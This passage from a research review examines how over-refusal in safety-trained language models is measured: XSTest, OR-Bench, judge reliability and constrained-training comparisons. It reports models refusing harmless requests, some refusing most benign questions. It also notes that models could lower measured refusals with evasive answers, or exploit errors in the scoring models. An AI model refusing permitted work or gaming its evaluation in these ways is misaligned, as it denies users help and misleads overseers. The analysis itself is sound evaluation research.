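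The test has only 250 safe prompts, so its refusal rates are imprecise. Mistral-7B with a cautionary system prompt partially refused 23 of them, or 9.2%. The standard error is √(0.092 × 0.908 / 250), or 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 3.6 points either way. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,200 prompts. A model that refuses none of the 250 could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2%.

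That calculation treats the prompts as a random sample, but Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand in equal groups. GPT-4 fully refused 16 safe prompts, and 13 of those were about the private details of fictional characters. GPT-4 would have looked much less prone to over-refusal on a test with fewer such prompts. Reporting the ten types separately is therefore useful when comparing two training methods, since a change in one type can account for most of the difference.

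XSTest has also become too easy for stronger models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted that Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. Their replacement, *OR-Bench*, has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, wrote toxic requests and then rewrote each as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. For example, it could turn a request about killing someone into a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other language models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless.

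The voting lets some harmful prompts through. Cui and colleagues found that the three models together accepted 16% of toxic prompts and 96% of safe ones. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were toxic, which they consider an overestimate, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. In a set of 80,000, that is more than 1,400 prompts. The harder subset consists of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts, so toxic prompts mislabelled as safe could make up a sizeable share of this subset unless later checks removed them. The refusal rate on the subset is therefore best used to compare models, not to estimate how often any of them wrongly refuses a prompt.

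Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones. This shows the trade-off is common among released models, but it doesn't show the frontier for any of them, because they differ in developer, size and training data. The paper's fitted curve isn't a frontier either, because it runs through the middle of the models rather than along the best of them.

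The Beam report shows why ordinary traffic needs a separate score. Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests in 15 sensitive categories, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons, which is a comparatively low rate. The rate was 87.7% for clearly harmless requests and 70.8% for permissible requests in a grey area. Reflection AI then ran Beam on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Beam refused 2.3% of them. The 12 other open-weight models in the comparison refused between 1.7% and 4.3%, so Beam is quite typical on ordinary traffic.

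Both results can be true because sensitive requests are rare. Suppose 2% of ordinary prompts are harmless but sensitive, and one model refuses 10% of these while another refuses 30%. Their overall refusal rates would differ by 0.4 points, less than the gap between Beam and the models that refused least. Ordinary traffic is therefore good for estimating how many users are affected, but poor for detecting changes in how a model responds to nurses, novelists or security researchers. Some WildChat prompts may also be harmful under a given developer's policy, so the right refusal rate isn't zero.

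### What counts as a refusal

Röttger and colleagues labelled the XSTest responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model says that killing time is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time at an airport. Counting partial refusals as well as full ones raises the refusal rate on safe prompts from 9.6% to 18.8% for Mistral with its cautionary prompt, and from 38% to almost 60% for Llama 2 with its original system prompt.

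Evasive answers are harder to detect. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant. Reflection AI labels refusals separately from "pivots", in which the model doesn't do what the user asked but gives substantive help with something else, such as advice on prevention. But it still counts a request as answered when the model stays general, withholds detail or covers only part of the request, so general remarks about closing programs would pass as an answer to the question about killing a Python process. A model could therefore reduce its measured refusals by giving vaguer answers.

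People also disagree about where refusal ends and deflection begins. Reflection AI had three people label each of 600 responses. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.6 with all the labels and 0.8 when refusals and pivots were merged. Reflection AI's judge, a language model, matched the majority label 91.5% of the time. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports about the same rate for its own judge on 150 responses. In 12 of its 13 mistakes, that judge counted a qualified answer as an answer when the scoring rules called for a refusal. Both results suggest that automated judges are fairly reliable on clear answers and clear refusals, and least reliable on the careful and evasive answers in between, which matter most for choosing a cost limit.

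A simpler way to detect refusals is to search responses for stock phrases. Cui and colleagues tried this on their 80,000 prompts and found that the results differed from GPT-4's labels by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Early versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 refused 49% and 73% of the prompts, so errors of that size hardly matter for them. For a model that refuses 2.3% of ordinary prompts, a 2.4% error would be as large as the refusal rate itself.

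Phrase matching works best when refusals use stock wording. Zhang and colleagues found that half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful instructions began with the same few words saying it could not provide information. They then trained models to explain what was wrong with a request. A phrase matcher would probably miss many refusals written this way and make such a model look less restrictive than it is.

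The large WildChat sample doesn't reduce this kind of error. Sampling error on Beam's 2.3% is only about 0.1 points, but the judge's error could be several times larger. Reflection AI checked the judge on responses from the sensitive categories, and the judge may be more or less accurate on everyday requests. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the responses it marked as refusals, and a larger random sample of the rest, would make it possible to correct the estimate.

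The most helpful change would be to give each harmless prompt a short list of what a good answer must contain, such as the command for stopping a process. A judge could then mark whether the response includes each item, and report refusals, deflections and incomplete answers separately. This takes more work than asking for a score out of ten, but it would distinguish a careful answer from an evasive one.

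### Scores that miss over-refusal

Learned scores can hide over-refusal completely. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained separate models for and against helpfulness and harmlessness, and combined the differences between their parameters. They built one version with DPO and another with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

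| Version | Learned helpfulness | Learned harmlessness | Benign questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

The PPO version dominates on the learned scores alone, but it refused about seven in ten TruthfulQA questions, which rarely call for a refusal. The same thing happened with a smaller Llama model. Readers cannot tell from a frontier drawn only from learned reward and cost whether it includes models that over-refuse like this.

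Liang, Hsu and colleagues also trained a Safe RLHF baseline, which refused 21.2% of the benign questions. Reward Soup, which merges two models trained for separate objectives, refused 18.9%, with slightly better harmlessness according to GPT-4o. Neither baseline was tested across a range of settings, so the results give little information about their frontiers, but they confirm that over-refusal is a problem for models trained this way.

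Scoring responses with the reward and cost models used in training makes the measurement even less reliable. Training searches for responses that these models score favourably, including some that they score wrongly. A method that optimises harder will find more of these errors and may look better because of them. A fair test therefore needs different scoring models, preferably trained on different data, and some human judgements to check them against. Reflection AI's test is only partly independent, because Beam's safety training used a judge with a similar scoring rule.

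General-purpose judges have biases too. Wachi and colleagues noticed in early experiments that GPT-4 rated two safety-trained models, including Beaver-v2, as more helpful than people did. Earlier evaluations had scored helpfulness and harmlessness on the same adversarial prompts. A judge may well rate a polite refusal of a dangerous request as helpful, so the same refusal raises both scores.

To fix this, they scored helpfulness on 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, and harmlessness on 83 adversarial prompts. This is a clear improvement, but it can miss over-refusal. They chose benign prompts that were unlikely to lead to harmful content, so a model could refuse every question that merely looks dangerous and still get a good helpfulness score. The samples are also small, so for a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is almost 9 points on the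 benign prompts and almost 11 on the adversarial ones. That is wide enough to hide most plausible differences between frontiers.

### Frontiers from a threshold

Training dozens of models is expensive, but researchers can draw a detailed frontier from a single model by adding a filter and varying its threshold. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with the version of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues had used. It gave each response two harm scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and an uncertainty score based on how improbable its words were under the model. If any score was above its threshold, the system replaced the response with a one-line refusal.

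MultiRisk sets the thresholds one after another so that the average cost of the refusals caused by each filter stays within a budget. Joshi and colleagues varied each budget over 101 values while holding the other two fixed. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data, each with 500 examples for setting the thresholds and 500 for testing, and plotted the average with a band of one standard error. This gives a smooth curve with far more points than a sweep of training runs could provide.

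The budgets limit the cost of refusing, so a bigger budget allows more refusals. MultiRisk minimises the total unhelpfulness of the responses that get through, which falls when fewer get through, even if the filter has removed good answers. Neither axis of the curve measures harm directly. The ten splits reshuffle the same examples, so the bands are probably too narrow for new prompts, and they can't show how much the results would vary if someone trained the model again.

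Refusal Tokens comes closer to the graph needed here. Jain and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to begin each response with a marker that labels it as a refusal or an answer. The model refuses when the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a threshold set by the developer. Testing a range of thresholds on 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer produced a curve of correct refusals against mistaken ones. Many of the requests were unanswerable or based on false premises rather than harmful, but the procedure would work equally well for harmful requests.

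The same trick can serve as a control for constrained training, and it takes little compute. Before claiming that a new method improves the frontier, researchers could add an adjustable refusal threshold to an existing model and check whether the new model still answers more harmless requests at the same level of harm. If it doesn't, a filter would have worked at least as well as the training. A model that gives careful answers could pass this test, because a filter can only keep the original answer or replace it with a refusal.

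### An audit of the main comparisons

The table shows whether the researchers in ten of the main comparisons tried several limits or weights, tuned the baseline, scored the results independently and counted refusals of benign requests. Han's experiment comes closest to a fair test, but it used only two constant weights and too few benign prompts to detect a moderate change in over-refusal. None of the others compares an adjustable multiplier with a well-tuned constant weight and also counts refusals of benign requests.

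| Comparison | Limits or weights swept | Baseline tuned | Independent scoring | Benign refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | One constrained run | Seven weights, coarsely spaced | GPT-4, on the same adversarial prompts for both measures | No |
| Liu and colleagues | One limit | No, used a released model | No | No |
| Wachi and colleagues | Many weights | No, used released models | GPT-4, on separate prompts | No |
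| Huang and colleagues | Eight safety targets | No, used a released model | GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| LARA | Weights above and below the predicted one | No, used a model trained by another method | Separate reward and cost models | No |
| RePO | One limit | Partly, on one of two starting models | GPT-4o, for safety only | No |
| CS-RLHF | Two penalty settings | Unclear, limits not given | Human evaluators and WildGuard | Only indirectly |
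| Hounie and colleagues | Three average limits and three per-example settings | One constant penalty | GPT-5.1 and a cost model | No |
| Han | Two limits | Two constant weights | Separate language model | Yes, on 100 prompts |
| Liang, Hsu and colleagues | Only for their own method | One setting per baseline | GPT-4o and human evaluators | Yes |
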